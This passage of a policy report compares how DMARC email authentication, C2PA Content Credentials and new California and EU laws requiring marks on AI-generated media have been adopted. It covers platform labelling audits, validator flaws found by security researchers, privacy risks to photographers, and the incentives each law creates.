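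New adopters can also hide the progress of older ones. Between the first and last scans, 2,258 domains went from having no record to level 1, nearly the same number as the 2,225 that moved from 1B to 3B or 4B. Repeated snapshots could therefore show the same share of domains at p=none even as thousands of owners moved to stricter policies.

### A plateau in the top million

Berezin, who measures email infrastructure for a marketing company, scans a list of the million most popular domains every day. On 18 July 2026, 458,467 of them had a DMARC record. Only 46.9% of those records were enforcing, which Berezin defines as having a policy to quarantine or reject all mail that fails the check. That share had fallen 0.44 percentage points in thirty days.

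The most common record was `v=DMARC1; p=none;`, which 58,064 domains published exactly. Another 32,682 published it without the final semicolon. Together, the two versions make up a fifth of all the records and well over a third of those that were not enforcing. Neither includes an address for reports. Berezin reasonably infers that owners copied these starter records to satisfy a checklist and never looked at them again.

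Berezin also finds a jump in the number of published records after the 2024 rules, and concludes that the rules "demonstrably did not" move DMARC from published to enforced. The jump is good evidence that the rules increased publication. The conclusion about enforcement is less secure, because a thirty-day fall could reflect many new adopters starting at p=none, as they did in the study by Länge and colleagues.

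The longer trend is more encouraging. A 2021 study by Tatang and co-authors, cited by Länge and colleagues, found that almost 75% of DMARC records had p=none. By Berezin's count, 53% of records were not enforcing five years later. The samples and definitions differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and none of these studies shows whether the 2024 rules helped. Domain owners who published a record only to keep sending to Gmail may later read the reports and start enforcing, but the rules give them no reason to do so.

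### Why published adoption rates differ

Published figures for DMARC adoption seem to contradict one another. In *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, Chenard (2026) reports that 64.0% of domains with a DMARC record were enforcing it in August 2026, a month after Berezin found 46.9%. A 2025 study by Kondo and co-authors, which Länge and colleagues cite, puts effective use below 20%.

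Berezin's and Kondo's figures differ much less when both use the same denominator. Berezin's 46.9% is a share of domains with a record. As a share of all one million domains, it is 21.5%, close to Kondo's figure, which is a share of all domains. Headlines seldom state the denominator, and in this case the choice of denominator more than doubles the result.

Measured adoption also depends on which domains are counted, because popular domains adopt these standards more often. Chenard's data come from about the top 100,000 domains, while Berezin's come from the top million. Czybik and colleagues found SPF on 60.2% of the top million domains in 2023, and they list an earlier study of 168 million domains in which 25.0% had it.

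Different definitions explain some of the remaining gap. Länge and colleagues studied a list about the same size as Chenard's and found a similar share of domains with records, but only 47% of valid records were at level 3 or 4. They count a domain as unprotected if its subdomain policy is none, whereas Chenard describes enforcement only as asking receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail authentication. Chenard's scan was also more than a year later. The published figures do not show how much each difference contributes.

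Many of the numbers also come from companies that sell email security. Chenard runs one, and Agari, Proofpoint and Valimail all offered help with DMARC while they were counting federal domains. Anyone can check their scans against the same public records, but surveys are harder to check. EasyDMARC's *Study Reveals High Risk* (2024) reported that more than six in ten IT decision-makers had failed to meet the Google and Yahoo rules, but some of them may work for organisations that send too little mail for the bulk rules to apply.

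### Is the comparison between the mandates fair?

Google can't give orders to the companies that send mail to its users, as a government can to its own agencies, but it can refuse their mail. That is a stronger penalty than DHS had. DHS relied on plans, reports and scans, and at the deadline the Executive Office of the President had p=reject on only 9 of its 25 domains.

The mailbox providers probably accepted p=none because a stricter rule risked blocking genuine mail, not because they lacked the power to impose one. DHS had about 1,300 domains to deal with, many of which sent no mail, and it could talk to every agency. Google's rules applied to a vast number of senders it did not know, including companies that had forgotten which suppliers sent mail for them and universities whose staff post to mailing lists. A sudden requirement for p=reject would have blocked a lot of legitimate mail,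 and Gmail's users would have blamed Google for some of it. Google also gets much of what it needs from SPF and DKIM, which help it judge a sender's mail whatever policy the sender publishes.

The two figures also cover different populations. Comparing 74% of federal domains with 46.9% of Berezin's records makes the government's approach look better than it was, because many federal domains sent no mail. The comparison also treats every popular domain with a DMARC record as if the bulk rules had applied to it.

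A fairer test is to follow the same agencies as their deadline changed. In January 2018, when the directive required only p=none, Proofpoint found 37% of federal domains at p=none and 15% at p=reject. By October, when the directive required p=reject, 10.9% were at p=none and 62% at p=reject. The share at p=none fell by about 70% in nine months, even though some agencies were publishing their first records then. Länge and colleagues followed popular domains with no enforcement deadline, and 11% of those at 1B moved to enforcement in eight months.

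Federal agencies had easier domains and more supervision, so the whole difference cannot be credited to the higher requirement. But these agencies could have enforced DMARC before October 2017, and few did. Large companies were also free to enforce it, yet in July 2018, when 52% of federal domains had p=reject, Agari found it at only 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. There is strong evidence that a deadline for enforcement moves many domains that would otherwise stay at p=none, but much weaker evidence on how many bulk senders could meet a deadline without losing genuine mail.

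The mailbox providers could have asked for more without taking that risk. DHS required an address for reports within 90 days, while it still accepted p=none. If Google, Yahoo and Microsoft had done the same, the two copied texts that make up a fifth of Berezin's records would not have satisfied the rules. Some owners would have ignored the reports, but the others would have learned which suppliers' email they needed to fix before enforcing the policy.

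## Content Credentials: how they work and where they are lost

When a social platform shrinks a photo to fit its feed, it changes the signed data and so breaks the photo's Content Credentials, just as a mailing list breaks a DKIM signature by adding a footer. A mailing list alters a message that another organisation has to check, but a social platform does both, so it could read the credentials before altering the file and show viewers the result. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that platforms often did not do this.

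### Making and checking a manifest

Suppose someone asks an AI image generator for a picture of a flooded railway station. A generator that supports the standard takes these steps before it delivers the file:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard types, and companies can add their own. One compulsory assertion records the actions performed on the file, in this case "created", and a field in it marks the source as an AI system.
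2. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's data, and puts it in a second compulsory assertion called the hard binding. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It combines the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest, and usually embeds the manifest in the file.

A validator, the software that checks the picture, recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. It also checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. The certificates are the same type used in HTTPS, and the list serves the same purpose as a browser's root store. C2PA keeps its own list because vouching for a camera or an image generator is a different task from vouching for a domain name.

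The private key normally belongs to the software or device that made the file, not to a person. A valid manifest therefore shows which tool signed the file and that nobody has changed the protected data since. It does not show that the content is true, because a camera signs a photo of a staged scene the same way it signs any other photo.

If the user crops the station picture in an editing program that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest and records the original picture as an "ingredient". It validates the original's manifest at that moment and stores the result, because later software usually won't have the original file and so can't recompute its hash. Editing the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard leaves a gap in its history. The next program that supports the standard can sign the picture in its current state, but can't record the changes made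 in between.

Certificates also expire. A trusted timestamp can show that a signature was made before the certificate expired, so validators can keep accepting it. Timestamps are optional, and a signer who omits one can add it later only while the certificate is still valid.

### Finding a manifest that has gone missing

Anyone can remove a manifest from a file, and people often do so by accident. The standard offers two ways to find it again, and both require someone to have stored a copy in an online repository.

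One way to find a picture's manifest is through an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the picture that carries an identification number. A validator reads the number and retrieves the matching manifest from a repository. Another way is through a fingerprint, which software computes from the picture's visible content, so near-duplicates have similar fingerprints. Fingerprinting doesn't change the picture, but the match is only approximate, and C2PA recommends that a person review it.

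Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the company's 2026 evaluation, finds that an invisible watermark linked to a signed manifest can support a high-confidence result even after someone has stripped the manifest. It rates fingerprints much lower because they can't support that level of confidence and can be expensive at scale, though they help with manual investigations. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so its praise for manifests carries less weight than its doubts about fingerprints.

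A validator also has to know which repository to search. C2PA's public list of watermarking methods can give the repository's address, but in September 2025 members were still testing prototypes of a more general lookup system.

### Who has to act, and what they gain

Several companies have to do some work for the label on the station picture to reach a viewer, and most of the benefit goes to someone else.

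| Link | Who must act | What they must do | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Maker of the generator or camera | Sign each file | Evidence of responsible behaviour, or a selling point for news photographers |
| Editing | Maker of the editing program | Check the old manifest and write a new one | A feature for professional customers |
| Upload | Social platform | Read the manifest before processing the file | Data for ranking and moderation |
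| Recompression | Social platform | Store the result, or sign a new manifest for each smaller copy | Little, unless it intends to show the result |
| Display | Social platform | Show a label where people will notice it | Some trust from users, and perhaps complaints from creators |
| Viewing | Viewer | Notice the label and understand it | Less risk of being misled |

A news photo usually passes through a picture editor's software and the newspaper's publishing system before it reaches a platform. Journalists and others at a June 2026 event on verification found the standard difficult to implement, according to Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*. The newspaper has more to gain than the platform, because readers could confirm that the picture came from the newspaper, but only if the platform lets them.

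When the platform recompresses a picture, it can preserve the information in two ways. It can sign a new manifest for each smaller copy and name the uploaded file as an ingredient, so that anyone can inspect the history. Or it can record in its own database that the picture is AI-generated, show a label and discard the manifest. The second is cheaper and still informs the viewer, but a fact-checker who downloads the picture will find no manifest in it. A test for labels and a test for manifests can therefore give different results for the same platform.

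### Two audits of the labels

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, spent three weeks posting AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to see whether the platforms would label them. In this first audit, published in October 2025, it found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app generator but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label output from their own tools.

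Indicator ran its second audit in March 2026. It made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Google's tools had also begun attaching manifests more consistently, so some of the improvement may have come from the generators rather than the platforms. Whether a label appeared depended on the tool that made the file, the platform and the device used for the upload.

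IPTC traced many of the failures to a mismatch between the metadata that generators write and the metadata that platforms read. OpenAI and Google put the AI declaration in a signed manifest but follow different versions of the specification. Meta AI puts the same declaration in an unsigned metadata field that IPTC maintains.

| Platform | OpenAI's manifest | Google's manifest | Meta AI's plain field |
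|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Recognised | Recognised | Missed |
| Pinterest | Recognised | Missed | Recognised |
| Instagram | Apparently not read | Apparently not read | Recognised for some images |

YouTube also labelled everything from OpenAI, but neither YouTube nor TikTok recognised Meta's field. IPTC inferred all this from the test results, without seeing the platforms' software.

LinkedIn and Pinterest thus got the same score, though each missed a different generator. Recognising two of the three generators would produce a score of 67% if each generator supplied a third of the posts. If Meta's tool had made 80% of the pictures, LinkedIn would have labelled only 20%. So the audits are good evidence about which combinations of tool and platform work, but they can't show what share of AI pictures in an ordinary feed is labelled. That share also depends on generators that don't mark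 their pictures.

IPTC recommends that every generator write both the manifest and the plain field. This would take little effort and would have helped with several of the failures in the table. However, anyone can edit the plain field without leaving a trace, because it is unsigned.

### Looking for the manifest itself

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) reported a test of whether Content Credentials survive being uploaded. The newspaper made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file had the credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

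One clip per platform can't establish a failure rate, and some of the platforms had promised less than the test required. Meta and Pinterest had committed to labelling AI images but not video, and Snapchat had no apparent connection with the standard. But TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Credentials could also be missing from the start, because the version of Sora that OpenAI offered to software developers didn't attach them.

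Manifests are rare on news sites too. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* page reports that, by 1 July 2026, a crawler had found them in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Thirteen of the manifests were valid, one no longer matched its file, and one had an expired certificate. Four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own website, and the other 11 were on seven news sites.

OpenAI had signed six of these manifests, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any. Almost no provenance data recorded by cameras at capture was reaching readers of the sites in this sample.

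Because so few credentials are in circulation, viewers can infer as little from a missing one as from a missing signature on an email. On whether people should distrust media without credentials, C2PA says "Maybe" and adds that it does not want unsigned media to become second-class.

### Cameras, phones and certified products

There has been more progress in the devices that create photos and videos. According to Google's account of the design, the camera app on its Pixel phones attaches credentials to every JPEG photo, so photographers don't have to choose to add them. Hosting companies spread HTTPS in a similar way. Google Photos preserves a photo's history through later edits and displays it in the photo's information panel. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* counts the Pixel 10 and a Sony professional video camera among the main advances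 of 2025. Although the initiative promotes the standard, both products exist and put signing into ordinary use.

In January 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies favoured Content Credentials in the US Department of Defense guidance *Content Credentials*, and noted that the technology was on a fast track to become an ISO standard. The UK government began Government Communications' *Content Credentials* trial on some of its own material in October 2026.

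TikTok's promotion to C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 is harder to interpret. C2PA (2026) announced alongside it that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. But those labels came from Content Credentials, watermarks, and creators who labelled their own work, so the total cannot be used to work out how many manifests TikTok read. It also excludes AI-generated items that TikTok missed.

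Apple has its own method. The iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026, has an optional mode named Reference Image. Gregory, who leads the human rights organisation WITNESS and was briefed by Apple, explains how it works in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). The camera's sensor signs the raw data before any software can alter it. If the user later wants a viewable copy, Apple's servers check the signature, process the picture as little as possible and sign the result. Every Reference Image has the same Apple signature, so the signature doesn't reveal who took the photo.

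Microsoft had concluded that an ordinary offline camera needs secure hardware to give high-confidence results, and Apple's design includes it. But the design also gives newsrooms another system to support. Apple (2026) also plans to support SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to help people identify AI images. The largest companies may therefore read one another's marks without agreeing on a single standard for all media.

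### What the security researchers found

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough criticism, written by researchers at the NSA, the firm Hacker Factor and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They analysed the specification, several validators and the programme that certifies products, and concluded that the standard does not achieve its own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

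Validators don't have to check whether a certificate has been revoked. After a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one certified validator still reported the image's signature as valid while another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found that an attacker can replace a file's timestamp unnoticed. The signature may not cover every part of a file. The researchers changed the location recorded in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning. Validation can also fail when nobody has altered the file. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later.

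C2PA answered earlier critics in September 2025, before this analysis appeared. It argued that certificates of this type have worked for decades in browsers and PDF documents, that timestamps keep old signatures valid, and that its conformance programme holds products to the specification. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound. They object to how C2PA has put it together, and the certificates' long record in browsers doesn't resolve that objection. The Arizona image also shows the limits of leaving a safeguard optional.

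The dispute over C2PA's conformance programme, which opened in 2025, matters most for adoption. Companies sign a legal agreement, supply evidence that their product conforms, and then appear on a public list. C2PA says that the programme allows third-party testing and guarantees that products work together. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, certification rests largely on what companies report about themselves, and nobody examines the product's behaviour or source code. If so, certification is not a conformance test. They studied an early version, but the disagreement between two certified validators about the Nikon image is hard to reconcile with a guarantee that products work together.

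The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, include some of the changes the researchers suggested. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

These flaws are most serious when a manifest is used to show that a photo is real, because a forger gains a lot by faking the manifest. They matter less for a "made with AI" label, because a fraudster who wants a fake picture to pass as genuine will just delete the manifest. But Microsoft warns of attacks that reverse the signals. For example, someone might use an AI tool to change one trivial detail in an embarrassing but genuine photo, so that platforms label it as AI-edited and viewers dismiss it. Showing viewers which part of the picture changed would help.

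### Overpromising and false confidence

The research organisation RAND warns more broadly in its commentary *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security* that advocates should not promise more than these systems can deliver, according to the consultancy page Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argues that marks may create false confidence in content that appears genuine.

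For example, suppose 40 of the 100 pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels half of them. Of the 80 pictures without a label, 20 are AI-generated. Labelling lowers the chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated from 40% to 25%, but a viewer who assumes every unlabelled picture is real will still be wrong about one in four. Labelling helps this viewer only if they remain somewhat suspicious of unlabelled pictures, and a platform that advertises its labels as reliable discourages that suspicion.

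C2PA states in its own documents that credentials do not judge truth or cure misinformation. Golaszewski and colleagues say that promotional material and public statements by advocates have sometimes been less careful. This criticism is therefore partly about marketing, which better engineering won't fix.

### A record that can identify people

Information that helps an editor trust a photo can also help a hostile government find the photographer. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* found that users can remove some sensitive assertions but not others, and that products can override the specification's privacy guidance. C2PA acknowledges in its own harms assessment that governments could misuse the system.

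*C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published by WITNESS in July 2026, describes seven scenarios of misuse. About thirty experts reviewed them, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026). In one, a documentary filmmaker gives her name when she installs an editing program. The program attaches her name to every file she exports, and the setting that would stop this is in an advanced menu she has never opened. When she sends a clip to a press freedom group, meaning to stay anonymous, the file includes her name. Masnick's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes the scenario at length, along with a warning that someone could work out a photographer's movements from times and places across months of published work.

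The scenario is hypothetical, but a badly chosen default could cause it without any break in the cryptography. C2PA correctly replies that its core specification leaves out people's identities and that names enter only through an optional extension. But the filmmaker's program used such an extension, and the option to leave names out can protect only people who know about it.

More private designs are available. Google describes its Pixel credentials as "Verifiable, not personally identifiable". Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, sets out methods that range from pseudonyms to full anonymity. For instance, a photographer could prove an affiliation with a news agency without revealing, even to the agency, which of its photographers had signed.

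Protecting privacy can weaken security. C2PA made checks for revoked certificates optional partly because an online query can reveal what a viewer is looking at. It also allows parts of a file to stay outside the signature so that a user can remove a location later. Golaszewski and colleagues think C2PA could have avoided both weaknesses without giving up privacy. A validator could download a complete list of revoked certificates, so that nobody learns which one it is checking, and an additional signature could cover the file after a user removes the location. Adopting these changes now would require C2PA to revise the specification and companies to update their products.

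### Why platforms are slow to show labels

Immature technology explains some of the failures, such as Pinterest's trouble with Google's manifests. Recompression also means that preserving a file's full history takes a lot of work. But LinkedIn read both Google's and OpenAI's manifests, and three platforms labelled everything from OpenAI. Other companies of similar size could presumably do the same. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement the standard "tomorrow" and lacked only the will to prioritise it.

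The clearest evidence of weak incentives comes from companies that own both the generator and the platform. Meta alone decides what its image tool writes and what Instagram reads. If a third of the 105 images posted on Instagram came from Meta's tool, Instagram failed to label at least 20 of those 35, because it labeled only 15 images in total. A lack of agreement between companies can't explain that. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who co-founded a deepfake detection firm, concluded from the first audit that disclosure was not the platforms' highest priority.

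Companies may have reasons that outsiders can't see. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the first audit's findings, and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, asked companies to name any specific technical obstacles so others could help solve them. This is a reasonable request, because a company with a real obstacle loses little by describing it. "Work in progress" could equally describe an obstacle or a lack of effort.

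The Nikon case and the altered location are good reasons not to put a badge of authenticity on a photo. They are weaker reasons to withhold an AI label when the generator's own maker has declared the picture synthetic. Parsons said some platforms already use the data internally, so they apparently find it reliable enough for that purpose. But a wrong ranking decision does less visible damage than a wrong label, and a cautious company might reasonably risk the first but not the second.

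Weak incentives therefore seem to be the main reason viewers don't see AI labels, with technical mismatches second. The doubts about badges that mark photos as real, however, are strong enough to justify waiting. AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* reports that, from 2027, California will bar large platforms from stripping provenance data. If labels then appear quickly, with little change in the technology, that would be good evidence that platforms could have shown them earlier.

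## Laws that require AI-generated media to be marked

On 2 August 2026, California and the European Union both began to require AI companies to mark the images, video and audio that their systems generate. Until then, marking had been mostly voluntary. In Indicator's March audit, even the best platforms labelled only two-thirds of the test posts. David Evan Harris, who helped write the California law, told Indicator that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

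### California's law and its two revisions

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) covered any company whose publicly accessible AI generator had more than a million monthly users. The company had to offer a free tool for checking whether a file came from its system, and let users add a visible label. It also had to put a hidden mark, or "latent disclosure", in every image, video and audio file it generated, with the company's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier. The law does not apply to text (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

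The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the start date of SB 942 from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The delay matched the EU's timetable and gave companies more time, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). Maxwell's *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that Josh Becker, the state senator behind the law, also said lawmakers wanted practical technical standards before requiring compliance.

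AB 853 also extended the law to companies that do not make AI generators:

- From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing, mass-messaging and search platforms with more than two million monthly users must check content for provenance data, meaning information about its origin and edits. They must tell users what they find and let them inspect it. They must not knowingly strip the data out if keeping it is technically feasible.
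- From the same date, sites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly offer one that leaves its output unmarked.
- From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must let users record the device and time in a hidden mark, with this setting on by default.

SB 1000 rewrote the generator rules on 30 September 2026, 59 days after they took effect. As Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains, the law now covers every publicly accessible generator, however few users it has. Companies can send users to another organisation's checking tool instead of building their own and no longer have to offer a visible label. Minor changes such as cropping and resizing do not require a mark.

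The revision also fixed a mismatch between the two earlier laws that would have let an AI company comply by using a mark no platform had to look for. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), Becker explains that SB 942 let AI companies use marks that followed no common standard, while AB 853's requirement that platforms read marks covered only those that followed one.

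Dropping the visible label was more controversial. Becker argued that such labels imply that everything without one is authentic. The industry group TechNet called the requirement "unfeasible", while the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to the change because a visible label is the easiest way for people to learn where content came from. The change probably does little to help deceivers, who would have declined the optional label. But Becker's argument applies equally to the information that platforms must show from January, because many AI-generated pictures will lack that too.

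### A standard the law does not name

California's law requires platforms to read data that follows "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body", but it never mentions Content Credentials. SB 1000 requires a generator's mark to be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards" (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). In the same bill, the legislature explained that the law should not depend on one technology because provenance technology "is still developing".

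Content Credentials are the obvious way to mark AI-generated media, but a manifest may not be enough by itself. The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible, and anyone can delete a manifest. A private watermark is harder to remove, but other companies' software may not be able to read it. The safest course is therefore to use both.

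The wording of AB 853 also affects version mismatches, because it requires platforms to detect "any" provenance data that follows a qualifying specification. On a plain reading, Pinterest could not defend itself by showing that its software reads OpenAI's manifests but not Google's. That would give platforms a reason, which they lacked when labelling was voluntary, to keep up with new versions.

Because the law helps only standards that are already widely adopted, a new and better specification would still have to reach critical mass without that help.

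### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark output in a form that machines can read and detect. Unlike California's law, this requirement covers text. The article also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to tell people when an image, video or recording is a deepfake. Deployers must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest as well, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

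Article 50 does not name a specification either. The European Commission says marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking account of the state of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards".

On 10 June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how companies should mark AI-generated media. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, found that no single technique could meet all the requirements. Companies that sign the Code must therefore generally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They must also offer detectors, usually for free, and by 2 February 2027 have a way for their detectors to work with one another's watermarks.

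Signing gives a company a recognised way to show compliance, and authorities may count it in the company's favour when they set a fine (Reed Smith, 2026). However, signing does not prove that the company complies. A company that does not sign must convince national authorities that its own method is adequate, and can expect more questions from them.

New systems had to mark their output from 2 August, and those already on the market had until 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

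### Signatures and working detectors

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, Midjourney, TikTok or Adobe. Meta signed only the providers' section, not the one on labelling deepfakes.

The number of signatures, like C2PA's member count, is a poor measure of adoption because many signatories are small consultancies and marketing agencies. Companies that haven't signed may still mark their output; Adobe was attaching manifests long before the Code existed.

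Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* gives better evidence. In August, Indicator and WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies whose products had enough users to fall under California's original law. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

The audit took place within days of the law taking effect, so some companies may still have been preparing to comply. But they'd had nearly two years' notice, including the seven-month postponement. Piedmont Exedra asked Meta and Google whether they had met the deadline, and neither replied.

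Some of the seven may now comply without having built anything, because SB 1000 lets a company direct users to someone else's tool if the tool can read the company's marks and users can easily find it from the generator. The revision also ends any lawsuit filed under the old rules over conduct that the new rules allow. Future compliance figures could therefore improve partly because the requirement became easier to meet.

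### Which links the laws cover

The two laws put most of the burden on the company that makes the generator. Only California's law also gives duties to the platforms that receive the file.

| Link | California | EU, under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Creation by AI | Generators must mark images, video and audio | Providers must mark these and text |
| Creation by camera | Marks on by default in new devices from 2028 | No duty |
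| Editing | AI tools must mark all but minor changes; ordinary editing programs have no duty | AI tools must mark output, except for standard editing; ordinary programs have no duty |
| Upload | Large platforms must read provenance data from January 2027 | No duty for platforms that only host other people's content |
| Recompression | Large platforms must not knowingly strip the data from January 2027 | No duty for such platforms |
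| Display | Large platforms must show what the data reveals from January 2027 | Deployers must label deepfakes; platforms need not |
| Viewing | No duty | No duty |

Suppose someone in France uses an AI generator to make a picture of a real railway station under water and posts it on Instagram as a joke. The generator's maker must mark the file, but the person who posts it has no duty to label it, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Instagram has no duty to label it either. The Commission's final guidelines, which Reed Smith summarises, confirm that a platform is not a deployer if it only spreads AI content that others made. The guidelines strongly encourage platforms to support labels but cannot require it under Article 50. The picture can therefore reach thousands of people without a label, even though everyone involved has complied with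 Article 50.

From January, California will require Instagram to check for the mark and make the result "clearly and conspicuously available". This may not require a label on the picture itself. The platform must provide an interface that shows whether provenance data exists and gives the AI system's name, and it may link to the full record. A court might have to decide whether a notice that appears only after a tap is conspicuous enough.

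California's duty also depends on the data still being present. If someone posts a screenshot of the station picture, the manifest is lost, and the platform does not have to find another way to tell that the picture is synthetic. News sites are not on the law's list of platforms, so they can continue to strip manifests from the photos they publish. Sites may not knowingly offer models that leave their output unmarked, but a person who downloads a compliant model can try to disable the marking, and SB 1000 does not require the model's maker to monitor for this.

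China and India have put more of the duty on platforms. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require platforms to check files for hidden marks and add visible labels. If a platform finds other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated media. China also issued a compulsory national standard for the labels, whereas California and the EU left the choice of format to industry. India's rules of February 2026 require large social platforms to ask users whether an upload is AI-generated, check the answer and label the content. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to Article 50 because it places the duty mainly on companies that supply AI products and services.

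### Incentives, lock-in and nominal compliance

The best argument for these laws is that platforms had the technology but too little reason to use it. Penalties give them a reason, and there are early signs of an effect. Indicator found that some companies publicly committed to watermarks only after the laws took effect. Only the timing suggests that the laws caused these commitments, but it is hard to think of another reason for several companies to make the same promise in the same weeks.

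The penalties differ greatly, however. California's is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. If a court treated a platform's failure to show provenance data as one continuing breach, a year of it would cost about $1.8 million plus the other side's legal fees. A large platform might find that cheaper than rebuilding the way it processes uploads. Under the EU's law, a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, but the duties this fine enforces do not cover displaying other people's content. The EU's larger fine therefore applies to marking, where companies had already made the most progress, while failures to display provenance data fall under California's smaller penalty.

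The objection that early regulation locks in an immature standard is weaker here, because neither law names a specification and California revised its rules within two months. But the January duty covers camera-captured content as well as AI-generated content, so platforms will have to show camera records to the public before C2PA has fixed the flaws that Golaszewski and colleagues found. The law limits the duty to data that "reliably indicates" a file's origin, so a cautious platform has some room to withhold doubtful records. California would have done better to require AI labels first and wait a year or two to require camera records.

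Leaving the standard open can make the law harder to enforce. Before the EU's rules took effect, experts warned that technical gaps and the lack of common standards could undermine enforcement, according to Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026). An authority can hardly fine a company for using the wrong format if no rule specifies the right one.

Compliance in name only is the more serious risk. Ball (2026) observes in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a provider can meet the EU's marking duty while someone who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Free detectors help only people who already suspect a picture is AI-generated, and even they may not know which company's tool to use. In the worst case, they would have to upload the picture to a dozen sites. The Code's February deadline for watermark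 detection should reduce that problem, at least among the companies that signed.

Hidden marks are still worth requiring, because a platform cannot show information that the generator never recorded. Like a DMARC record with p=none and a report address, they are useful mainly if someone acts on the information, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require platforms to show it.

From January, the same platforms will be legally required to display provenance data in California but not in the EU. Someone could repeat Indicator's audit with accounts in both places. If labels became common in California but stayed rare in the EU, that would be strong evidence that the legal requirement caused the change. If labels became common in both, the requirement might still be the cause, since a company may prefer to build one system for all its users, but the audit could not prove it.

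## What the three standards have in common, and the predictions that follow

HTTPS now protects nearly all browsing, but few domain owners ask receivers to stop forged mail, and platforms leave many AI-generated pictures unlabelled. Large companies backed all three standards early, so their support can't explain the difference. The parties that had to act faced different costs, rewards and penalties.

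| | HTTPS | Email authentication | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Site operators, until hosting companies and Let's Encrypt took over much of the cost | Domain owners, and mailing lists whose posts fail the check | Makers of generators and cameras, and platforms |
| Who benefits | The site and its visitors | Mostly people who would otherwise receive forgeries | Viewers |
| Does a lone adopter gain? | Yes, on the day it switches | A little, because large mailbox providers already check | Hardly, unless a platform shows the result |
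| Who checks | Browsers, on every connection | Mailbox providers, on incoming mail | Platforms, some of the time |
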